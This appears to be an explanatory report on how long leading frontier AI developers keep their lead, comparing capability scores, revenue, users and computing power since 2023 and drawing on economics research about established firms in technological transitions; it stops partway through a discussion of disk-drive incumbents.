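# How durable is leadership among frontier AI developers, and why it matters for safety

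## What does it mean to lead in AI, and how can a lead be lost?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of these models are large language models: programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks alone. Only a handful of companies build the strongest ones. The group has no official membership. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), counts both the developers with the most computing power and poorer ones whose models can compete worldwide. In December 2026 the main names are these:

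- OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the current boom in November 2022. It is still a private company.
- Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes Claude. It sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, in the largest stock market debut so far.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it.
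- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models in a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. It now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and some sources call it SpaceXAI.
- The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of their models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers a model has learned, and run them.

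### Five kinds of first place

"Leading" in AI can mean having the best released model, the best unreleased model, the most revenue, the most users or the most computing power. Different developers can lead on different measures. In late 2026, Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, OpenAI has the most users, and Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than either at the start of the year. Journalists who name "the leader" usually don't say which of the five measures they are using.

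Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them. Testers give models the same sets of questions and tasks, called benchmarks, and combine the results. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results, uses the overlap in which models took which benchmarks to infer which benchmarks are harder, and gives each AI model a single score for general capability. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks, which makes the index less reliable.

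In November 2026, which model led depended on which of three rankings was used. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two tied at about 174 on the ECI, according to the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI* (2026). On GDPx, a benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked Astra first but found it poor at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

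The gap between leading models can be smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. In Epoch AI's scores from the middle of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170. A change of leader on such figures means little. Which model leads also depends on the field. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI earlier in the year, Claude Fable 5.1 still beat it on programming, by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Because programming is so lucrative, second place overall can be the better commercial position. A high rank also doesn't guarantee good work. When six models were given tasks from Epoch AI's own office, none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

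Outsiders can't tell which company has the strongest unreleased models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well successive OpenAI models predict text, on a measure where lower is better. As Parekh reads the chart, GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76 and an unreleased model about 0.73. If those readings are right, the unreleased model is further ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best product, than GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of its predecessor. Anthropic has unreleased models too, and a research system running on one of them proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had stood since 2008, as Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. Prediction scores can't be compared across companies, because each developer measures them on its own data. Since both companies have models they haven't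 released, a ranking of released models partly reflects when each developer chose to release.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $13 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic had reached only $9 billion by the end of that year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to the finance writer Pejic (2026) in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.

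Some larger revenue figures are annualized. Anthropic's stock market filing gives one of $81 billion, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that annualized revenue is recent revenue, for instance one month's, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, that is well above what it has actually earned. Even four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Accounting practices also differ between companies, and Google is hard to place because it sells much of its AI to businesses inside larger packages of office software and cloud services. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

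Measured by users, the order reverses and ChatGPT leads. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a December report by the Chinese news site DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google announced in August that Gemini had a billion monthly users, as Gulf News reported in *User surge comes as Google reshapes AI unit*. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month, whom most of the weekly counts may miss, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the two figures suggest. But the lead is shrinking. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half in the first part of 2026.

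Developers need computing power to train models and run them for customers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI's first place is only probable. The estimates are also a year old, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing faster than OpenAI's. The figures count the computing power each company uses, whether it owns or rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, sometimes from competitors, as Anthropic does from SpaceX.

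### Measuring how long a lead lasts

A model lead is the time one model stays at the top of a capability ranking. A developer lead is the time one company stays at the top, even if it replaces its leading model with a newer one of its own. The two can differ greatly, as in a hypothetical year with two companies, Alder and Birch.

| Release date | Model | Score | Time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
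| 1 January | Alder 1 | 100 | 2 months |
| 1 March | Alder 2 | 104 | 3 months |
| 1 June | Birch 1 | 107 | 1 month |
| 1 July | Alder 3 | 109 | 2 months |
| 1 September | Alder 4 | 112 | 3 months |
| 1 December | Birch 2 | 115 | still on top |

By 1 December the top model has changed five times, and the median model lead is two months. The top company has changed only three times. Alder led for five months, Birch for one, and Alder for another five, so the median developer lead is five months. Looking only at models would make the industry seem far less stable than it is. The real median of about seven weeks, which The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, calls for the same caution because it also measures how long models led, not companies.

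The same table gives two more measures. The hazard rate is the chance that a leader loses its place in a given period, if it has lasted until then. Alder led for ten months in all and lost the lead twice, so a crude estimate of its hazard rate is one in five per month. Lead time is how many months the leader is ahead of the next developer. Birch did not match Alder's January score until June, so Alder's lead time in January was five months. Lead time is easy to confuse with the length of a lead, but a company can hold first place for years and never be more than a few weeks ahead. Observers also use lead time to compare groups of models. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

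Turnover occurs when the lead passes to another company or when the membership of the leading group changes. The group can change while the same company stays in first place. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had held first place since 9 June, but that the number of developers with a model scoring at least 51 on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks, as Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

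### How a lead passes

Succession occurs when a leading role passes to another organisation, which can happen in several ways. Sometimes a whole company moves with the role, sometimes a few people do, and often nothing does.

A developer usually loses its lead when a known rival overtakes it. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google's Gemini models then outperformed OpenAI's, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in sales to businesses by the spring of 2026. This account switches from model quality to revenue, which is the confusion described above. A developer can also fall behind by releasing a model late. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026. In August it was months behind schedule, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for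 competing laboratories. By October, however, Google was closer to the top of the ECI than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A firm new to a field (an entrant) can also take the lead from one already established in it (an incumbent). OpenAI was an entrant in consumer software when it launched ChatGPT, and it built an audience of about a billion people in under four years. Entrants sometimes arrive with a technological transition, a shift to a new way of making or designing a product, which can change who leads. The incumbent still has its complementary assets, which are the things other than the core technology that a firm needs to profit from it, such as chips, customers and distribution. Google is the obvious example, with its own chips, its own cloud business, and a search engine and phones on which it can offer Gemini. The four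 companies that joined the leading group in June and July 2026 are a weaker example of entry, since all had been training models for some time.

A merger or purchase transfers an entire developer, at least formally. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and combined it with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, in 2023. Google put Hassabis in charge of the combined team and made Jeff Dean chief scientist (*Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*). Three years later, both have left those posts. SpaceX's absorption of xAI is the most recent merger among the companies listed above.

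A lead can also be lost when staff leave to start their own company. Dean left to found one with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior figures in Google's AI work, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Departing staff can't take the models or chips. They do take tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and teams hold but have not written down, and this can be enough for a new company to overtake the old one. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, now earns more than OpenAI.

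None of the companies listed above has yet dropped out through financial collapse, but the sums involved are large enough that one could. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about eleven times its annualized revenue. By Pejic's count, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies keep their accounts differently. Pejic argues that money turns almost directly into model quality, so a company that can no longer raise any will soon fall behind. That seems too strong, since Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and still had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index by June. But a developer that could not pay for its chips at all probably would fall behind.

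A government could also block a release, deny a developer chips, bar it from public contracts, force a sale or take the company over. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which holds back Chinese developers without favoring any one developer elsewhere.

### Promises and policies

Frontier developers have made many voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release. A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The company names a capability that worries it, for example the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and chooses tests that would reveal it. It then sets out what it must do if a model reaches that capability, such as guarding the parameters more closely against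 theft or holding back the release until the model reliably refuses such requests. The company writes this policy itself and can change it.

A safety framework covers only the company that wrote it, and the people who know how to make it work may not join the developer that takes the lead next. So when the lead changes hands, or a developer gets new owners, the most capable models can end up under weaker safety promises, or with a safety team that has to relearn much of the job.

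## How often has the lead changed hands since 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for the next 352 days nobody, including OpenAI, released a model that scores higher on the ECI. The second-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch AI found that the top-scoring model changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead after GPT-4's lasted about seven weeks.

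In this count, a lead starts on the day a model comes out and ends when a company releases one with a higher score. Epoch AI used its current scores for the whole period, so the record shows who led in hindsight, which may differ from what people believed at the time. The scores don't cover pre-2023 models, some of which may also have had long leads, although Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely.

First place changes often, partly because the whole field is moving faster. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year after that. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. At 14 points a year, a one-point lead equals less than a month of progress.

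### Counting companies instead of models

Many of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own model. The table below groups Epoch AI's September 2026 scores into developer leads.

| Start | Developer | Models in first place | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
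| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | at most 87 |

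The total is again 17 changes up to Claude Fable 5, but only nine passed the lead to another company. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. Among the nine developer leads that had ended by June 2026, the median lasted 84 days.

OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on 1,020 of the 1,183 days between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, or 86% of the time, so the lead was less contested than even the twelve-week figure suggests. Excluding GPT-4's first year, the share is still 80%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the only other companies that have held first place. They took it from OpenAI five times and never kept it for three months. The last of those leads had ended by early September 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

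OpenAI's record doesn't depend on its slower, more expensive Pro versions either. If we exclude them, the lead still passes between the same companies on the same dates.

### Leads smaller than the measurement error

Most of these changes were small. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4, which had led for a year, by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI gives most scores a 90% confidence range (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have none, because it fixes their scores to set the scale). In 15 of the 17 changes, the new leader's range overlaps with that of the model it displaced. The two exceptions came in late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and then o1, each raised the record by at least six points. The lead passed to another company nine times, but only OpenAI's move past Anthropic in September 2024 was clear by this test.

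Overlap is a strict test, since two scores can differ reliably even when their ranges overlap. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads. Still, "OpenAI led on 86% of days" means OpenAI had the highest estimate on those days, often by a margin too small to measure reliably.

The summer of 2026 is a good example. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI by 161 to 160, putting Anthropic on top for the first time since 2024. In the scores behind Epoch AI's study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch AI refits all its scores together as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores drift a little, and here the drift was enough to change which model led.

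GPT-6 Astra's overall lead was wider. It scored 166 on the ECI, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous best, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee. But Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on 4 September. The firm then switched to a newer version of one of its tests and added another on automating office work. Both models scored 53 on the revised index.

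The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are tied on the ECI at about 174, so neither leads on that index. That score is close to the upper edge of the range that Epoch AI's trend projected for late November, so frontier progress may be speeding up again.

### The crowd behind the leader

A leading company is in a weaker position with ten rivals close behind than with one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measures how crowded the field has become. Its main source is LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 100-point advantage over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. The paper uses the eight categories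 that were available throughout, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader rose by a factor of 2.4, and the number within 200 points by a factor of 1.4. This suggests that the gaps did not shrink only because a few companies filled the rankings with near-copies of their best model.

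Raman and colleagues also asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For 12 developers with enough releases, they fitted this equation to each new release and category:

improvement = 0.48 × gap to the best rival + developer's usual progress in that category + general progress in that category that quarter + error

The 0.48 is the catch-up coefficient. A gap that is 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. If a developer is 60 points behind in coding and 40 behind in mathematics, the equation predicts that, all else equal, its next model will gain 9.6 points more in coding.

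The coefficient mostly reflects developers repairing their weak spots. It does not mean that laggards close half the gap every time, because the best rival keeps improving too. The equation also sets aside each developer's usual rate of progress, which is where a permanent advantage would show up.

It is fairly solid evidence of that. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, with a standard error of about 0.12. Luck could produce a similar pattern, because a model that happens to be rated too low in one category will seem to catch up the next time, even if nothing has improved. In a check for this, noise alone did not explain the result. The coefficient also stayed positive after controlling for a model's overall strength, although it was largest among weaker models.

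In the paper's theoretical model, developers divide their spending among capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. Catching up closes the gaps between them completely if extra investment brings less and less improvement and developers keep directing enough of that improvement at the capabilities where they trail. Neither condition has to hold, and gaps can persist if one developer keeps investing much more or is permanently better at turning money into capability.

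The models also still have different strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer's models were either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic's models were always relatively weak in the general English category, and those of the Canadian company Cohere were always relatively strong in creative writing. A customer may therefore have a good reason to stay with a model that has lost first place.

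Usage has also spread across more developers. The researchers analyzed 620 days of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models from many companies. Models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the text. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, which counts large shares more heavily than small ones, rose by a factor of 2.7. But OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and software picks the model automatically for some of its requests.

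Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Competition and model development constantly influence each other, so the data can't separate cause from effect. The gaps in Arena votes could also shrink even if the gaps in ability stayed the same, because people may find it hard to tell two very good answers apart.

### How far behind are the Chinese developers?

A model's lag is the time since some other developer first released a model that scored at least as high. On Epoch AI's September scores, DeepSeek's R1 had a lag of only five weeks when it came out in January 2025. The lag was seven and a half months for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and about four and a half months for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. From R1 onward, twelve Chinese models set a new Chinese record on the index, and their median lag was a little over five months.

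Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead higher, at about seven months, and links it to an advantage of roughly ten to one in computing power. This is compatible with the lower estimate because the lag is shortest on the day of a Chinese release and grows until the next one. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose level OpenAI had passed seven months earlier.

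The lag of open-weight models is now mostly the lag of Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. After its September revision, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for first among open-weight models, with scores of 53. The third, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, scored 42. The true lag may be larger than benchmarks suggest, since according to Epoch AI there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

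The Chinese developers have kept pace with an accelerating frontier, but none has led the ECI, and none has come within three months of the top since R1.

### Meta and SpaceX in 2026

Meta was close to the lead in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1 was one point behind the top model on the ECI. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points behind, at a level OpenAI had passed seven months earlier. Muse Spark, the first model in Meta's new series, narrowed the gap to six points in April 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among all developers on 4 September. In the revised index that followed, Muse Spark 1.3 scored one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

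SpaceX's AI unit also fell behind and has since been catching up. Grok 4 was the best model outside OpenAI in August 2025, but Grok 4.3 was more than nine points behind the leader when it came out in April 2026. Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap to about six points in August 2026, and Artificial Analysis ranked the company fourth in September.

The same ranking put Google seventh, behind Moonshot and Z.ai, but on the ECI in mid-August Google was ahead of Meta, SpaceX and Z.ai. The developers from third to eighth place were within about two points of each other, so a different choice of tests can reorder them. Those rankings also predate Google's Gemini 4.

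The order changes again if price counts. Artificial Analysis found that four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai) had models that no competitor beat on both score and cost per task. It also found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with a score of 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

### Users and revenue change hands more slowly

ChatGPT has had the most users since the boom began, through every change at the top of the ECI, though its market share is shrinking. The lead in revenue has changed hands once, when Anthropic passed OpenAI in 2026.

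OpenAI was growing very fast when Anthropic overtook it. Its revenue tripled from about $1.1 billion a month in August 2025 to about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. These monthly rates come from figures of $13 billion and $10 billion, which aren't directly comparable because the first is annualized and the second covers three months.

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the usage of frontier models at about 1,150, which is about what nine equal companies would score. The cloud platforms that host most large training runs score 1,410. Suppliers further up the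 chain are much more concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Customers use models from many companies, but most of the money goes to a few, so frontier AI looks far more concentrated by revenue than an index of 1,150 would indicate. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers, their third-quarter revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion would give an index of about 5,300. Google's AI revenue is hard to determine, but if it equaled OpenAI's, the index for the three together would still be about 3,600. Including smaller sellers, such as the Chinese developers, would lower that somewhat.

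### Is the group more stable than the order?

The next table uses the ECI to rank developers by their best released model in mid-August of each year, again with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Mistral is a French company.

| Rank | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic (130.0) | OpenAI (150.0) | Anthropic (162.5) |
| 2 | OpenAI (129.1) | xAI (146.9) | OpenAI (161.7) |
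| 3 | Meta (129.0) | Google (145.8) | Moonshot (157.3) |
| 4 | Mistral (127.5) | Alibaba (144.8) | Google (157.1) |
| 5 | Google (127.2) | Anthropic (144.4) | Alibaba (156.4) |
| 6 | Alibaba (125.3) | DeepSeek (142.0) | SpaceX/xAI (156.2) |
| 7 | DeepSeek (124.6) | Moonshot (140.6) | DeepSeek (155.2) |

The top seven companies in August 2026 were the same as a year earlier, but their order changed. Anthropic rose from fifth to first and Moonshot from seventh to third, while xAI fell from second to sixth. OpenAI and Google each slipped one place, and Alibaba and DeepSeek each moved by at most one.

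The gap between first and seventh place grew from 5.4 points in 2024 to 9.4 in 2025, then fell to 7.3 in 2026. Measured in time, however, the gap narrowed. In August 2024, DeepSeek was seventh and had not yet matched GPT-4, which was 17 months old. Two years later DeepSeek was seventh again, but its score was roughly what OpenAI's had been the previous winter. The last column also has a gap in the middle, where more than four points separated OpenAI from Moonshot. That is almost four months of progress at the recent rate.

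The leading group has been more stable than the order within it, and the set of companies that have held first place has been more stable still, with only three since March 2023. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Meta and Mistral fell out of the top seven, and xAI and Moonshot came in (xAI's first scored model dates from December 2024, so the company may already have been close). Membership can also depend on very small differences in score. In August 2026 Meta missed seventh place by 0.02 points, a year after Llama 4 had left it well outside. Mistral has not returned to the group, and its best model of spring 2026 was 19 points behind the leader.

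## When do established firms survive a technological transition?

The group of leading AI developers has been fairly stable since 2023, but in that time they have all been building large language models based on the same design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A bigger technological change could make it harder for them to stay ahead. Since the 1980s, economists and management researchers have studied how established firms fared when the technology of their industry changed. They disagree about why so many failed. Some blame outdated skills, while others blame the firms' habits, loyalty to existing customers or reluctance to undercut a profitable product.

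A firm can survive a technological transition by staying in business or, in a stronger sense, by staying among the leaders of its field. When digital cameras replaced film, Kodak competed in the new market and at one point had 28% of it in North America, but later went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemistry to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens. It became a $21 billion business with only about 5% of that in digital cameras, according to King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. For AI, staying among the leaders matters more than staying in business, because a company can stay rich without training models near the frontier.

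### When old skills stop being useful

Tushman and Anderson (1986) followed the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. In all three, sudden breakthroughs interrupted long periods of small improvements. Tushman and Anderson divided these breakthroughs into competence-enhancing ones, which make a firm's existing know-how more valuable, and competence-destroying ones, which make it useless (AcaWiki, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*). Quartz, for example, made much of a watchmaker's skill with tiny gears useless.

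The industry became more turbulent after competence-destroying breakthroughs, which new firms introduced, and calmer after competence-enhancing ones, which existing firms introduced. In both cases, the firms that moved first grew faster than the rest.

The weakness of this account is that the kind of change is easiest to identify after the old firms have failed. The same change can also be different in kind for different types of firm. Jet engines let airlines carry more passengers with much the same skills, but forced aircraft makers to rethink the whole plane.

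*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug discovery, argues that a firm's research performance depends on both whether its old skills become obsolete and whether it can get the new ones. A firm whose knowledge has become obsolete can still do well if it can hire, buy or learn what it now needs.

### The same parts in a new arrangement

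Some changes look minor but still ruin the leading firms. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explained this by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts work together. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one because it needs new parts and new science. A portable fan is an architectural innovation, which falls between the two. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but they now sit close together in a small housing and affect each other in new ways.

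Firms find such changes hard because they stop thinking about architecture once a standard design has taken hold. The fan company sets up a blade group and a motor group, which learn what to tell each other, what to ignore and which fixes usually work. These habits save time while the design stays the same, but when it changes, the groups may keep discussing the wrong things. A radical innovation at least makes it obvious that the firm has to learn something new.

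Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that position and expose circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected cost and sales data on every development project from 1962 to 1986, interviewed more than a hundred people, and asked the interviewees to correct their draft histories. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and each time a new entrant took the lead. The table gives shares of total sales up to 1986 for each generation of machine.

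| Generation | Leading firm | An earlier leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In 1973, Kasper Instruments sold about half of all contact aligners, in which the patterned mask touches the wafer. The contact could damage both, so the next generation, proximity aligners, held them slightly apart. Kasper was the first to offer this, but it treated the proximity aligner as a modified contact aligner and barely changed the mechanism that sets the gap. That mechanism hardly matters in a contact aligner, but the whole result in a proximity aligner depends on it and on how it fits with the other parts.

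When customers complained of inaccurate results, Kasper blamed errors in how they processed the wafers, the usual cause with its old machines. When Canon brought out a better proximity aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it a copy of their own. They had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners, so they overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later made the same mistake when it dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy. Even after GCA understood the threat, it struggled to respond because its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted.

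In nearly every one of these failures, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation, so lack of money or effort doesn't explain them. Henderson's follow-up on the same industry found that incumbents outspent entrants on some kinds of innovation but got much less for their money, according to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*.

The evidence is detailed, but most of the interviews took place in 1987 and 1988, after the outcome was known, and people who know that a company failed can easily find a blunder to explain it. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top management several times in the late 1970s. Henderson and Clark acknowledge these problems and call obsolete architectural knowledge a critical factor in the firm's decline, but not the only one.

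### Held back by good customers

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that leading firms often fail at things they are capable of doing. He developed the idea from the history of hard disk drives, the subject of his 1993 article *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*. As the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, different companies rose to prominence with each size.

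New, smaller disk drives at first held less data than the existing ones. Makers of mainframe computers, the best customers for 14-inch drives, had no use for them, so the established firms kept improving the large drives. Newcomers sold the small drives to companies building smaller computers. The small drives then improved until they were good enough for the established firms' customers, and by then the newcomers were well ahead. On this account, the incumbents fell behind because they listened to their customers, as good managers are supposed to do.

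Christensen called this disruptive innovation and applied it to many other industries. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), checked Christensen's own examples. King and Baatartogtokh broke the theory into four elements and questioned about 80 experts on the 77 cases in his first two books on the subject, with at least one expert for each case. To avoid leading the experts, the interviewers didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end.

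| Element of the theory | Cases with it, out of 77 | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 | Local butchers before large meatpacking plants |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | Surgery before endoscopy |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to | 47 | Postal services facing email |
| Incumbents lost a lot of ground as a result | 48 | Law schools facing online competitors |

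Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements of the theory, barely more than the four to five expected by chance if the elements were unrelated.

Defenders can reply that this reading is too strict. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) says that King and Baatartogtokh take the theory very literally, and Christensen and his co-authors (2018) complain that people widely misunderstand its core concepts. The experts may also have misjudged some cases. But the theory's own authors picked these examples to illustrate it, which should have favored the theory. Most of the mismatches involve the second element, which the theory can't easily drop because it explains why customers suddenly accept a simpler product.

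The theory has also made some poor predictions. Christensen and a colleague warned disk-drive makers not to ignore 1.8-inch drives. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, and the larger sizes dominated the market.

King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations for many of the 77 cases. In at least 40%, new conditions such as railroads or the internet gave large firms a bigger advantage, and only a few firms could stay profitable. In at least 30%, the established firms were outnumbered. If five established firms and a hundred newcomers each try a different idea, and all are equally good at choosing, a newcomer will have the best idea about 95% of the time. King and Baatartogtokh still think the theory is a useful warning to managers who underestimate a rival, but it is bad at predicting what most firms will do.

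### The cost of competing with yourself

Christensen blamed the way managers make decisions. An economist would ask whether the incumbents had good reason to wait. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an old product. A new product would earn $8 million a year but cut the old one's profits to $5 million, an effect economists call cannibalization. The company would gain only $3 million by launching it, while a newcomer with the same product would gain the full $8 million.

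However, if a rival is about to launch the new product anyway, the incumbent's old profits will shrink whatever it does, so it may as well launch first. This is the preemptive motive. The incumbent's development costs may also be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured all three forces in the disk-drive industry. The data, described in an earlier version (Igami 2013), come from trade reports covering 178 manufacturers over 23 years. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did so moved about two years later than the newcomers.

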